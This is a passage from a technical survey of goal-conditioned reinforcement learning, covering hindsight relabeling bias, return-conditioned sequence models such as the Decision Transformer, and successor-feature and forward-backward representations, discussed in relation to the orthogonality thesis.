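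In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) constructed a case in which the mistake is permanent. They gave the agent an extra action that sends it to a random state and freezes it there. Wherever the agent lands, HER counts the jump as a good way to get there. The agent learns to jump whatever its goal, and almost always misses it. In their experiment with a noisy navigation task, HER failed once this action was available, while a goal-conditioned learner without relabeling still succeeded.

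They also proved that HER has no such bias if the environment is *deterministic*, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and if every goal is reachable from every starting state. An action that leads to A once will then always lead to A from the same state, whatever goal the agent had when it chose the action, so relabeling leaves out no failures. The simulated robot arm is deterministic, so HER's successes there don't depend on inflated estimates. The bias becomes a problem when outcomes involve chance, and models trained to produce a stated return can make a similar mistake about luck.

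### Attempts to correct the bias

In an early diagnosis, *ARCHER* (2018) attributes the bias to an unjustified assumption that the policy would have chosen the same action if given the substitute goal. It compensates by using more aggressive rewards for relabeled experience than for real experience. Blier and Ollivier's proof suggests that this diagnosis is incomplete for methods that learn values, because in a deterministic environment there is no bias even if the policy chooses different actions for different goals.

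Blier and Ollivier's own remedy is to choose the second goal without looking at the outcome. After a step from state s to s′, their algorithm makes two updates:

q(s, a, achieved goal) ← q(s, a, achieved goal) + η

q(s, a, g) ← q(s, a, g) + η · [γ · max q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g)]

Here q is the value multiplied by the number of goals, η is a learning rate, and the achieved goal is the one that state s satisfies. The program draws g at random, independently of what happened. The top line gives the agent credit for the goal it achieved, so learning does not have to wait until the agent reaches a chosen goal by chance. The bottom line contains no reward. Once the estimates are correct, it lowers values by just enough, on average, to cancel the credit from the top line.

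This algorithm learned the task with the freezing action, where HER had failed, but it failed on a robot box-pushing task that HER had learned. Blier and Ollivier attribute the failure partly to high variance, since a goal drawn at random usually has little to do with the current state. Choosing more relevant goals would help, but it is not obvious how to do so without reintroducing the bias. *USHER* (2022) keeps HER and corrects it by importance sampling, and reports higher success rates in a range of environments that involve chance.

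*Policy gradient* methods need a different correction. These methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable if reward followed it, and they normally require experience from the current policy with the current goal. Here it does matter that the agent would have acted differently with another goal. Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Policy Gradients*, handle this by multiplying each reward by a ratio. If g is the desired goal and g′ the substitute, the ratio for a reward that follows t actions is

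[π(a₁ | s₁, g′) / π(a₁ | s₁, g)] × … × [π(aₜ | sₜ, g′) / π(aₜ | sₜ, g)]

where π(a | s, g) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s with goal g. If an attempt has five actions and each would have been half as likely with the substitute goal, its reward counts for 1/32 as much. The formula does not need to include the probabilities of the world's responses, because they are the same for both goals and cancel out.

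In a bit-flipping problem with 8 bits, this method found excellent policies more than 400 training batches sooner than a policy gradient method without hindsight. With 16 bits, it still learned, while the method without hindsight did no better than chance. In one version of the game Ms Pac-Man, however, the agent without hindsight ended up with the better policy, perhaps because Rauber and colleagues limited the agent with hindsight to three substitute goals per attempt to save computation.

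The exact correction is unbiased in theory, but Rauber and colleagues found that it made learning unstable, probably because products of many ratios vary so much. They instead used a version that rescales the ratios across attempts, which adds some bias but is more stable. Blier and Ollivier remark that this method has a bias similar to HER's. That seems to conflict with the proof for the exact version, but the versions in the experiments contain further approximations, and Rauber and colleagues acknowledge that some of these would not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data.

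The problem is worse in long attempts because the ratios for each step are multiplied together. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies relabeling to robots that take instructions in words. The typical ratio for a single step was 0.94, but the product over an attempt had a median of about two trillionths, and about one product in six was too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. The researchers used only the ratio for the current step and accepted the resulting bias. None of these corrections is clearly better than HER in all settings, and plain relabeling may still be the best choice where outcomes are nearly certain.

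### Relabeling as inference and as imitation

HER began as a heuristic, and later work has tried to say what it is doing in more general terms. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, connect it with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which observes behaviour and infers the reward function that the agent was trying to maximise. Relabeling, on this account, is the same inference applied to the agent's own past. For an attempt τ, the probability of giving it the label of task ψ should be proportional to

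p(ψ) · exp(R(τ, ψ) − log Z(ψ))

where p(ψ) is how common the task is, R(τ, ψ) is the total reward that the attempt would earn on it, and log Z(ψ) is roughly the total that a very good policy would earn. Suppose an attempt would earn 6 points on a task where good attempts earn 10, and 3 points on another where good attempts also earn 3. A program that compared only the points would choose the 10-point task. After subtracting what a good policy earns, the scores are −4 and 0, and the 3-point task is the better label. Without this adjustment, most attempts would end up with the label of whichever task pays the most.

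Relabeling with the final state follows from the formula if the reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere other than the goal, and 0 otherwise. Eysenbach and colleagues comment that this reward is "rarely the metric of success that we actually care about". Their version also works for goals that are not states to reach, such as running in a given direction, and for rewards that weigh several features of a situation. It sped up learning in simulated tasks of these kinds. This matters for orthogonality because relabeling is not tied to positions of boxes, although someone must still supply the family of possible rewards. The inferred task is one for which the behaviour would have made sense, and is usually not the one the agent was pursuing. The same behaviour may also make sense for several tasks.

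Another interpretation treats each relabeled attempt as a demonstration. Whatever the agent intended, it has shown one way of reaching its final state, and a policy could learn to copy its actions. Zhang and Stadie show that HER's value learning is partly a selective form of imitation. An action is sure to be the best choice only for reaching the very next state, and only if its outcome is certain. For later states, it may have been a detour. In the three-bit example, a policy that copied the relabeled attempt would learn to flip the first bit on the way from 000 to 001.

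Zhang and Stadie compared these approaches on five simulated tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts. In selective imitation, the agent learns values as in HER and also copies actions, but only those that brought it closer to the goal according to its own values.

| Task | Imitation alone | HER | HER plus imitation of everything | HER plus selective imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
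| Reach a place in four rooms | 78 | 86 | 83 | 96 |
| Land a spacecraft at a chosen place | 50 | 51 | 35 | 58 |
| Push a puck | 45 | 55 | 53 | 66 |
| Open a door to a chosen angle | 19 | 84 | 76 | 89 |
| Turn a valve | 17 | 20 | 17 | 28 |

Adding indiscriminate imitation to HER lowered the average success rate on all five tasks, while adding selective imitation raised it on all five. Several of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the difference is clear for opening the door. An attempt that reached its relabeled goal by a long detour counts as a success just like a direct one, so a policy that only imitates has no way to favor the direct route. A value function assigns the detour a lower value because it collects more rewards of −1.

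## Sequence models that are asked for a return

A policy that learns by imitation can tell direct routes from detours if it receives a label for how well each attempt went as an input. It can then learn from both good and bad attempts, and an operator can later ask for a good one. This is ordinary *supervised learning*, in which a program compares a network's output with a known answer, and it needs no value function. The known answer here is whatever the agent did at the time.

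### Rewards as commands

A value function estimates the return of an action. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed reversing these roles with a network that takes a desired return and produces an action. Each command to the network specifies an amount of reward and a number of steps in which to get it.

To make a training example, the program picks two moments from one of the agent's past attempts, then counts the steps and adds up the reward between them. It trains the network to repeat the action from the earlier moment when it is told to get that much reward in that many steps. An attempt of 1,000 steps provides about half a million examples, one for each pair of moments.

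Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. They illustrate it with a small environment in which the agent first chooses between two actions. Action a₁ earns 2 points and leads to a state where the only move loses 1 point, while action a₂ earns 1 point and ends the attempt. The right choice is a₂ if the command is to earn 1 point in one step, but a₁ if the command is to earn 1 point in two steps, because 2 − 1 = 1.

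An agent that only repeated its past would never improve, so the algorithm requests slightly higher returns than the agent usually achieves. It keeps the attempts with the highest returns and draws each new request from the range between the average return of the best ones and one standard deviation above that average. The agent chooses its actions partly at random, so it sometimes gets such a return by luck, and that attempt becomes training data. The algorithm was competitive with or better than standard methods on three of four simulated tasks, and slower on the fourth, balancing a double pendulum.

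Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether the agent followed its commands or had just learned to get the highest return it could. They asked a trained agent for a range of returns in a spacecraft-landing task and averaged 100 attempts for each. The correlation between requested and achieved returns was about 0.98. Most of the later training had used attempts with returns close to the maximum, so the network had retained what it learned earlier about getting lower returns. Some agents did not produce very low returns when asked.

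This result came only after a change to the network's design. Training was very unreliable when the command was simply placed next to the state in the input. It worked much better when the command could multiply signals inside the network, which made the command likely to affect the output. Giving an agent a goal input therefore does not guarantee that the input has much effect on its behaviour.

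### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the same idea to the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it. The Decision Transformer learns to predict the next action from a sequence of this form:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, R̂₃, s₃, a₃, …

Here s is a state, a is an action, and R̂ is the *return-to-go*, the undiscounted return from that step to the end of the attempt. The training program has a record of the whole attempt, so it can calculate every return-to-go. At each step, the model's input includes only the most recent steps, usually 20 for simulated robots and 30 for Atari games, and nothing later in the sequence.

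The training loss applies only to actions. If the agent chooses from a fixed list, the loss for each step is

−log p(aₜ | recent returns-to-go, states and earlier actions)

which is small if the model gave a high probability to the recorded action. If actions are continuous, like the forces on a robot's joints, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. The program averages the loss over steps. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from also training the model to predict states and returns.

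When the model acts, an operator supplies the first return-to-go, and the program subtracts each reward from it. If the operator asks for 90 points and the first action earns 4, the next return-to-go is 86. Without this subtraction, the model would still be asked for 90 more points near the end of the attempt, when almost no recorded attempt had that many left to earn.

All of this happens *offline*, meaning the model learns from a fixed set of records and can't gather more. For Atari games, Chen and colleagues used 500,000 steps, or 1%, of another agent's training history. They compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading value-based method for offline data, and with plain imitation of all the data. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 100 is the score of a professional player.

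| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

These averages come from only three runs, and the Breakout runs varied so much that the Decision Transformer's lead over CQL in that game is uncertain. On nine datasets from simulated walking and running robots, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for plain imitation.

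The method did especially well when credit assignment was hard. In one task, the agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room, and open a door in a third, with a reward only at the door. Chen and colleagues trained on 10,000 attempts by an agent that moved at random and succeeded about 3% of the time. The Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of its attempts, and CQL in 13.3%. A value function has to pass credit back from the door to the key step by step, whereas return labels link having the key directly to the reward. Simply imitating only the successful attempts reached 95.1%, so the transformer itself was not essential.

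On the robot data, imitating only the best tenth of the records did about as well on average as the Decision Transformer, which suggests that the poor attempts taught the model little. On Atari, where data were much scarcer, the Decision Transformer did far better than imitation of the best tenth, scoring 106.1 against 2.5 in Pong and 267.5 against 28.5 in Breakout. Even weak players track the ball and move the paddle, and the model could apply what it learned from them to stronger play. Much of this gain comes from having more data, since plain imitation of all the records scored 85.2 in Pong. But the result suggests that different levels of performance can draw on a common skill, much as different target positions did for the robot arm.

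### Requests beyond the data

Chen and colleagues varied the requested return over a wide range and measured what the model achieved. Requested and achieved returns were strongly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly in Pong and for two of the simulated robots. In Seaquest, the model could still follow requests somewhat above the highest return in its data, so Chen and colleagues conclude that it is "sometimes capable of extrapolation".

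The Atari scores above came from asking for about the highest return in the data for Breakout and Pong, and about five times the highest for Qbert and Seaquest. Even so, the model did no better than plain imitation in Qbert. For one running robot, asking for half of expert performance worked better than asking for full expert performance, because the data for that robot contained mostly low returns. The best request is therefore not always the highest, and finding it can take trial runs, which are not always possible in the offline setting.

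### Every attempt as a demonstration

Return conditioning is a form of hindsight relabeling, with a return in place of the goal. Upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer label each record with the return the agent got, even if it was trying to get a different one. For example, a game of Pong lost by 21 points becomes a correct demonstration of how to lose by 21 points. These methods learn to copy the recorded actions, whereas HER learns values from its relabeled records.

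Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, do the same with states instead of returns. Their method, *goal-conditioned supervised learning*, takes a state and action from an attempt and the state the agent reached h steps later. It trains the policy to repeat that action in the first state when the goal is the later state and h steps remain. An attempt of 50 steps provides 1,225 examples. The agent then makes new attempts with the improved policy, and the program relabels and trains on those too.

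The method deals with detours by defining success as being at the goal when time runs out, with no credit for arriving early. In the three-bit example, the detour from 000 to 001 is therefore a valid way to be at 001 after three steps. The policy takes the number of remaining steps as an input, so it can use a different route when only one step remains. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this objective favours reliable routes over short but risky ones.

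They prove that in a deterministic environment, the policy that best imitates the relabeled data also has the highest possible chance of reaching its goals, provided the data include every action in every situation. They report better results than value-based and policy gradient methods on several simulated robot tasks. Zhang and Stadie later found that imitation alone did worse than HER, so it is doubtful that this advantage is general.

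*Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching* (Furuta, Matsuo and Gu, 2021) puts all these methods into one framework. The program computes a summary I(τ) of each attempt τ and trains the policy to imitate the attempt with that summary as its label. An operator later asks for a summary z, and the agent does well if I(τ) for its new attempt is close to z. The method is a Decision Transformer if the summary is the return, and goal-conditioned supervised learning if it is the final state. Furuta and colleagues also use the distribution of states an attempt passes through as the summary, and they train another version to imitate a new behaviour from a single example.

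The same training procedure handles both goals and returns, so the difference between them is what the label describes. This difference is crucial for the orthogonality thesis.

### Performance as an input

A return measures how well an agent did one fixed task. In Pong, a request for a 20-point win and a request for a 15-point loss specify different values of the same score. No request can make the agent try for long rallies or anything else the score leaves out. Changing the request changes the level of performance, but the reward function still defines what counts as doing well. The Decision Transformer's results are therefore not further evidence that an agent can switch between objectives.

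Return-conditioned models bear on the half of the thesis about levels of intelligence. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes. Changing the goal given to a goal-conditioned agent moves it along the goal axis, while changing the return requested from a return-conditioned agent seems to move it along the intelligence axis. With the same weights, the return-conditioned agent can play like a beginner or like the best player in its data. Chen and colleagues describe the requested return as a way to specify the policy's expertise.

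However, the request changes only how well the agent performs. A network given a low request is still able to play well, and it does so when given a higher one. The data and training impose an upper limit on performance, and the request mostly selects a level below it. Nobody doubts that a capable agent could be made to do a task badly. Bostrom's claim concerns the upper limit, because it is about how much ability could go together with a given goal.

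It is also unclear how the model produces a low score. Much of the poor play in these datasets comes from early versions of an agent that was still learning, so a low request may make the model imitate a clumsy player. Or the model may play well until it has nearly reached the requested total and then stop scoring, which would make it a skilled player with an unusual aim. A close match between requested and achieved returns is compatible with both explanations.

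One could object that the requested score is itself a goal, and that an agent that finishes with 5 points whenever someone asks for 5 is very good at achieving it. Srivastava and colleagues take a similar view when they define a successful agent as one that correctly follows many different commands. On this view, changing the request changes the goal, and competence is how closely results match requests. But then every goal is an amount of the same quantity, an even narrower range of goals than positions on a table.

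The range widens if the label contains several returns. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy that takes a list of returns, one for each objective. Suppose a robot's records include its speed and the energy it saved. A request for high speed and low energy savings requires different behaviour from a request for low speed and high energy savings, and neither behaviour is simply better. The request then expresses a trade-off, which is much closer to a choice of objective, although the choice is limited to quantities that someone decided to record.

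Schmidhuber also proposed commands that combine a return, a time limit and a final state to reach. If an agent could follow a wide range of such commands, an operator could set its goal and its level of performance separately. Such an agent would model Bostrom's two axes more closely than either kind of agent alone. Srivastava and colleagues tested only commands about returns and time limits, so their experiments don't show whether the goal and the level of performance would be independent.

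### Luck in the data

A return reflects luck as well as skill, and the label doesn't distinguish between them. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a single choice among three actions. The safe action always earns 1. Gamble A earns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average return is −2.5. Gamble B also loses on average, and it never earns exactly 1. The data come from an agent that chose the three actions equally often. The expected results of 300 tries are as follows.

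| Action | Tries | Tries that earned 1 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Gamble A | 100 | 50 | −2.5 |
| Gamble B | 100 | 0 | below 0 |

Of the 150 tries that earned 1, the agent gambled in 50. A model that imitates those tries will therefore choose gamble A a third of the time when the request is 1. Its average return will be

1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 ≈ −0.17

The operator asks for a return of 1, which the safe action always gives, but the model gambles because its training examples with that return include gambles that paid off and exclude those that didn't. This is hindsight bias with a return in place of a goal. More data would not help, because the proportion of gambles among those examples would stay the same. When Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on this problem, its average return was −0.02 even with the best choice of requested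 return.

The general formula for the policy that the model learns, given unlimited data, is

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

where β(a | s) is how often the agent in the data chose action a in state s, P(R | s, a) is how often that action led to return R, and P(R | s) is how often any action did. For gamble A, this gives 1/3 × (1/2)/(1/2) = 1/3. The policy depends on how often each action produced exactly the requested return. What the action earned the rest of the time has no effect.

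Paster and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks hide this problem because most Atari games and simulated robots are deterministic or nearly so. Srivastava and colleagues had already acknowledged that their method isn't guaranteed to get the best results when outcomes involve chance. They suggest that it may still work if chance plays a small part, because the agent sees the result of each action and can adjust.

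### Conditions for return conditioning to work

Even a small amount of chance can make a model that is asked for a return choose badly. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, constructed an example with two actions. If the level of chance is 1%, the good action earns a return of 1 in 99% of tries and 0 in the rest, while the bad action earns 1 in only 1% of tries. If the data contain 100 tries of the good action and 9,900 of the bad one, each action has 99 tries that earned 1. A model asked for a return of 1 will then choose between the actions evenly and average 0.5, although always choosing the good action would average 0.99. Asking for a different return can't fix this, because the only other return in the data is 0.

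Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method does work under three conditions, if it has unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model:

- *Return coverage*: from every starting state, at least a fraction α of the attempts in the data got the requested return.
- *Near determinism*: each action in each state has one usual result, and the chance of any other result is at most ε.
- *Consistency*: the requested return falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

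If each reward is between 0 and 1 and an attempt lasts H steps, then

average requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Suppose an attempt lasts 10 steps, unusual results have a chance of one in 1,000, and a tenth of the recorded attempts got the requested return. The shortfall is then at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2, out of a maximum return of 10. If only one attempt in 100 got that return, the limit rises to 10.2, which is more than the maximum return and so guarantees nothing. In a deterministic environment, ε is 0 and the agent gets the requested return. It acts optimally if the operator requests the best possible return from its starting state, but the operator has to know what that return is.

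Coverage can be very hard to achieve even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe one in which a random agent rarely takes the good action but would have to take it many times in one attempt to get a high return. For attempts of 20 steps, the data would need to include on the order of 10 billion attempts. A value-based method can work with far fewer because the good steps it needs can be spread across different attempts.

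The same difference appears when good behaviour is spread over several attempts. Suppose some attempts go from A to B and then fail, while others start at C, pass through B and succeed. An agent at A should go to B and then do what the successful attempts did. An agent can learn this with a value function, because the successful attempts raise the value of B, which in turn raises the value of A. A return-conditioned model has no successful attempt from A to imitate. Researchers call combining parts of different attempts *stitching*, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning can't do it in general, even with unlimited data.

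In special cases, a sequence model can combine segments of different training examples into a new route. Chen and colleagues trained a transformer on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points and then had it find short routes to a fixed goal. About 16% of its routes were new combinations of segments from different walks. However, in this experiment, unlike in their others, they also had the model predict the returns-to-go and favoured high ones at every step.

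In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' tests, value-based methods did much better than return conditioning at guiding a four-legged robot through mazes, where an agent had to combine parts of wandering attempts. Return conditioning did well when it learned to handle a pen from 25 good but not optimal human demonstrations. With so few demonstrations, one of the value-based methods was very unstable, but the value-based methods did better with 5,000 attempts.

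These results limit what a requested return can show about competence. The request selects among levels of performance that are mostly already in the data, and going beyond those levels usually requires something else, such as a value function or new experience.

### Repairs

Schmidhuber's original proposal included a way to handle chance by labeling experience with the expected return from the agent's actions instead of the return it happened to get. In the gambling example, the wins and losses of gamble A would then both be labeled −2.5, and a request for a return of 1 would produce only the safe action. These expected returns are difficult to estimate in larger problems.

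Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, does this by grouping attempts according to what the agent did. One network assigns each attempt to a group, and a second network predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the group. Training pushes the first network to choose groups that don't improve the second network's predictions. If a group contained only lucky gambles, knowing the group would make the outcome easy to predict, so training discourages such groups. A further term in the loss rewards groups that help predict the agent's actions, since otherwise the first network could put every attempt in the same group. The program then replaces each attempt's return with an estimate of its group's average return and trains the policy as before.

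This design follows from a theorem that applies to any label, including a goal. An agent that imitates labeled attempts can reliably achieve what the label describes only if the label carries no information about how chance events turned out. A final state often does carry such information, because an agent may have reached it by luck.

The researchers compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and CQL on the gambling problem and two games. One game was Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes failed to play in the rightmost column, so an agent could win by luck if it kept placing its pieces there. The other was a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The table shows the average return for the best request, and the highest possible average is 1.

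| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Paster and colleagues state that the return-conditioned agent never averaged more than 0.2 in Connect Four, which conflicts with the 0.80 in their table. ESPER scored higher than either figure. The returns it achieved were also closer to those requested, and in 2048 more data narrowed the gap further. The return-conditioned agent did not improve when its data grew from 5% of the set to all 5 million steps. However, ESPER requires a reasonably accurate model of how the environment responds to actions, and its two competing networks can be sensitive to training settings.

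ESPER corrects for luck, but it doesn't by itself let a model combine parts of different attempts (stitching). *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) looks for improvements with guarantees. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls stitching the central limitation of Decision Transformers and covers several variants that aim to overcome it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that return conditioning alone can't close the gap with value-based methods.

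## Learning about the world before any objective is given

An operator can ask a return-conditioned model only for different amounts of one reward, which someone chose before training. Other agents take a whole reward function as input. They first learn where their actions lead, and an operator later specifies the reward for each outcome. These agents fit the orthogonality thesis more closely than a robot arm that is given a target position, because they become competent before anyone chooses their goal.

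### Successor features

The simplest version needs a list of events that might matter. André Barreto and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, extended it. They assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φₙwₙ

The *features* φ are a list of numbers that records what happened in the step, such as picking up an object or knocking into something. The weights w specify how much each kind of event is worth. The *successor features* ψ of an action are the discounted totals of these events that the agent can expect if it takes the action and then follows a certain policy:

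ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ(first step) + γ · φ(second step) + γ² · φ(third step) + …

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value is the same weighted sum of successor features:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The weights do not appear in ψ, so the agent can learn ψ before it receives any weights. It does this with ordinary value learning, treating each feature in turn as the reward.

Suppose a delivery robot at a junction follows a policy of driving to the end of whichever corridor it enters, and the discount factor is one half. In the left corridor it picks up a parcel on the first step, then picks up another and has a collision on the second. In the right corridor it picks up one parcel, on the second step. If the features are parcels and collisions, the successor features are (1 + 1/2, 1/2) = (1.5, 0.5) for turning left and (0.5, 0) for turning right.

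| What the operator wants | Weights | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels, regardless of collisions | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Parcels, with a heavy penalty for collisions | (1, −3) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Collisions | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

The robot turns left for the first operator, right for the second and left for the third. Its knowledge of the corridors stays the same, and that knowledge is as useful to an operator who wants collisions as to one who wants to avoid them.

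This is a cleaner split than the one in a universal value function approximator, whose goal embedding contained part of the building's layout. A new wall would change ψ but not w. But ψ also depends on the policy, and here it describes only what happens if the robot drives to the end. With the weights (1, −3), the robot's best plan is to turn left and stop after the first parcel, for a value of 1, but it can't discover this from ψ.

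Agents of this kind therefore store successor features for several policies, each learned for a different task. Given new weights, the agent works out the value of each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting behaviour is at least as good as each stored policy. It may still be much worse than the best possible. If the stored successor features are exact, the shortfall in value is at most

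2/(1 − γ) × (largest size of φ) × (distance from w to the nearest stored task's weights)

With a discount factor of 0.9, the first term is 20, so the guarantee weakens quickly as new tasks differ more from the old ones.

Borsa and colleagues replaced the stored collection with one network, ψ(s, a, z), where z is the set of weights for which the policy is best. The value of an action is then ψ(s, a, z) · w. A universal value function approximator uses one goal input to determine both which policy the agent follows and how it values outcomes. Using z for the policy and w for the values lets the agent consider how policies suited to other tasks would perform on the current one.

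All of this still requires someone to choose the features in advance. An agent that might have to reach any place would need a separate feature for each place, and in a continuous space there are infinitely many.

### Forward and backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed the need for a list of features. Their agent learns how often a policy will visit each situation. Let M(s₀, a₀; s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent will take action a in state s if it starts with action a₀ in state s₀, with later visits discounted. The value of an action is then the sum, over all states and actions, of visits multiplied by reward:

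Q(s₀, a₀) = Σ M(s₀, a₀; s, a) × r(s, a)

This works for any reward function, but a full table of visits would be enormous, and each policy would need its own. Touati and Ollivier approximate the table with two lists of d numbers, much as Schaul and colleagues factorized their table of values:

M(s₀, a₀; s, a) ≈ F(s₀, a₀, z) · B(s, a) × ρ(s, a)

The forward representation, F, summarises where the agent will go from its current situation. The backward representation, B, summarises how the agent can get to a situation. ρ is each state-action pair's share of the training data, and z is a list of d numbers that identifies a policy. In each state, policy z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

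To give the agent a reward function r, the program averages over the training data:

z = average of r(s, a) × B(s, a)

The agent then follows the policy with that z. Substituting the approximation of M into the formula for Q shows why this works. The sum of ρ × r × B is the average that defines z, so the value of an action under policy z is F(s, a, z) · z. Policy z always chooses the action that maximises this quantity, and a policy that always takes the highest-valued action under its own value function is optimal.

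If F and B are exact, the agent has an optimal policy for every bounded reward function, with no further learning or planning. If their average error is at most ε, the policy's return falls short of optimal by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward.

Training uses no rewards. The program draws a random z, a step from the data, and an unrelated state and action to treat as a possible destination. It then adjusts F and B so that the predicted visits to the destination equal one visit if the agent is already there, plus γ times the visits predicted from the next state. Sparse rewards aren't a problem, because every step reaches some state and so provides information. The data still have to cover the environment well, because the method doesn't solve exploration.

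In a small example of the arithmetic, four squares lie in a row. Squares 1 and 2 form the left room, squares 3 and 4 form the right room, and each square appears equally often in the training data. For simplicity, the reward depends only on the square. After training, B is (1, 0) for both squares on the left and (0, 1) for both on the right.

An operator wants the robot to stay in the left room and assigns a reward of 1 to squares 1 and 2. The average of reward times B is

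z = [(1, 0) + (1, 0) + (0, 0) + (0, 0)] / 4 = (0.5, 0)

The robot is in square 3, and the discount factor is 0.9, so its discounted visits to all squares add up to 10. If it goes left and stays there, 9 of these visits are in the left room and 1 is in the right. Each room makes up half of the data, so the entries of F are twice these totals, and F is (18, 2). The value of going left is 18 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 = 9. If the robot first goes right and then turns back, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 of the visits are in the right room and 7.29 are in the left. The value is then only 7.29, so the robot goes left.

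### Rewards that the vector leaves out

The same robot can't follow an instruction to prefer square 1 to square 2. A reward of 1 on either square alone gives z = (0.25, 0). A reward of 1 on square 1 and −1 on square 2 gives z = (0, 0), the same as if every reward were 0. Multiplying both rewards by 1,000 makes the choice between the squares much more important but leaves z at (0, 0).

Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that the agent generally treats any reward uncorrelated with its learned features, B, as zero. The features are learned in training rather than chosen by hand, and they can keep only some of the differences between situations. Touati and Ollivier expect them to keep differences over long distances and blur local details. In a maze of four rooms, an agent with 25 features often stopped right next to its goal instead of reaching it.

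*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. The robot with four squares and two moves would need eight. With fewer, the agent's estimates of the best achievable value will be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some reward functions. A continuous environment has infinitely many pairs, so no vector of fixed size is enough, however large the network that produces it.

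These are worst cases. Touati and Ollivier argue that a vector of 2n numbers is enough for navigation on an n-dimensional grid, and about 100 numbers were enough for navigation in the game Ms. Pacman, where the agent saw only the screen. A short vector saves space by leaving out some rewards. Most of these may be ones nobody would want, but Bostrom's thesis is about nearly all possible goals, including the odd ones.

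Even an exact representation covers only rewards that depend on the current state and action, so it leaves out goals about past events unless the state records those events. Designers may also restrict B to part of the state to make learning easier. In Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier trained B on the player's position alone, so an operator could forbid certain places but could not reward the agent for avoiding the ghosts as they moved.

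### Results in mazes, games and humanoid control

Touati and Ollivier compared their forward-backward agent with goal-conditioned Q-learning in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in Ms. Pacman. Success rose with the length of the vector, and at the best length their agent matched the goal-conditioned one. In Ms. Pacman, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen, ordinary goal-conditioned learning failed completely. It worked once the researchers added hindsight experience replay, but the forward-backward agent learned faster. They ran each method with three random seeds.

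The agent also handled tasks that goal-conditioned training doesn't cover. To make it reach a target while avoiding certain places, the researchers set z to B(target) minus a multiple of B for each forbidden place. To make it reach the nearer of two targets, they set z to B(first target) plus B(second target). The correct values for the second task are not the sum of the values for each target, so the agent did more than add two skills together. The researchers show example routes for these tasks but report no success rates. In Ms. Pacman, the route around the forbidden places reached the target but was longer than necessary.

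Comparing the agent with one trained only on the task in question is a better way to see how much competence it gives up for its wider range of goals. A comparison with goal-conditioned agents doesn't show this, because those agents are generalists too. Touati and Ollivier expect that their method may not be the best for any particular reward and suggest further training on the actual reward when that matters.

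*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a comparison. It presents Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated human body of 24 connected parts. An operator can give the model a reward function, a pose to reach or a movement to imitate. For a pose, z is the value of B for that pose, and for a movement, z is the average of B over the recorded frames. Researchers call this *zero-shot* control because the model does no further learning for the new task. Tirinzoni and colleagues describe the model as better than earlier unsupervised methods and competitive with methods trained for specific tasks. They claim that one set of weights performs nearly as well as those specialized methods on several kinds of task.

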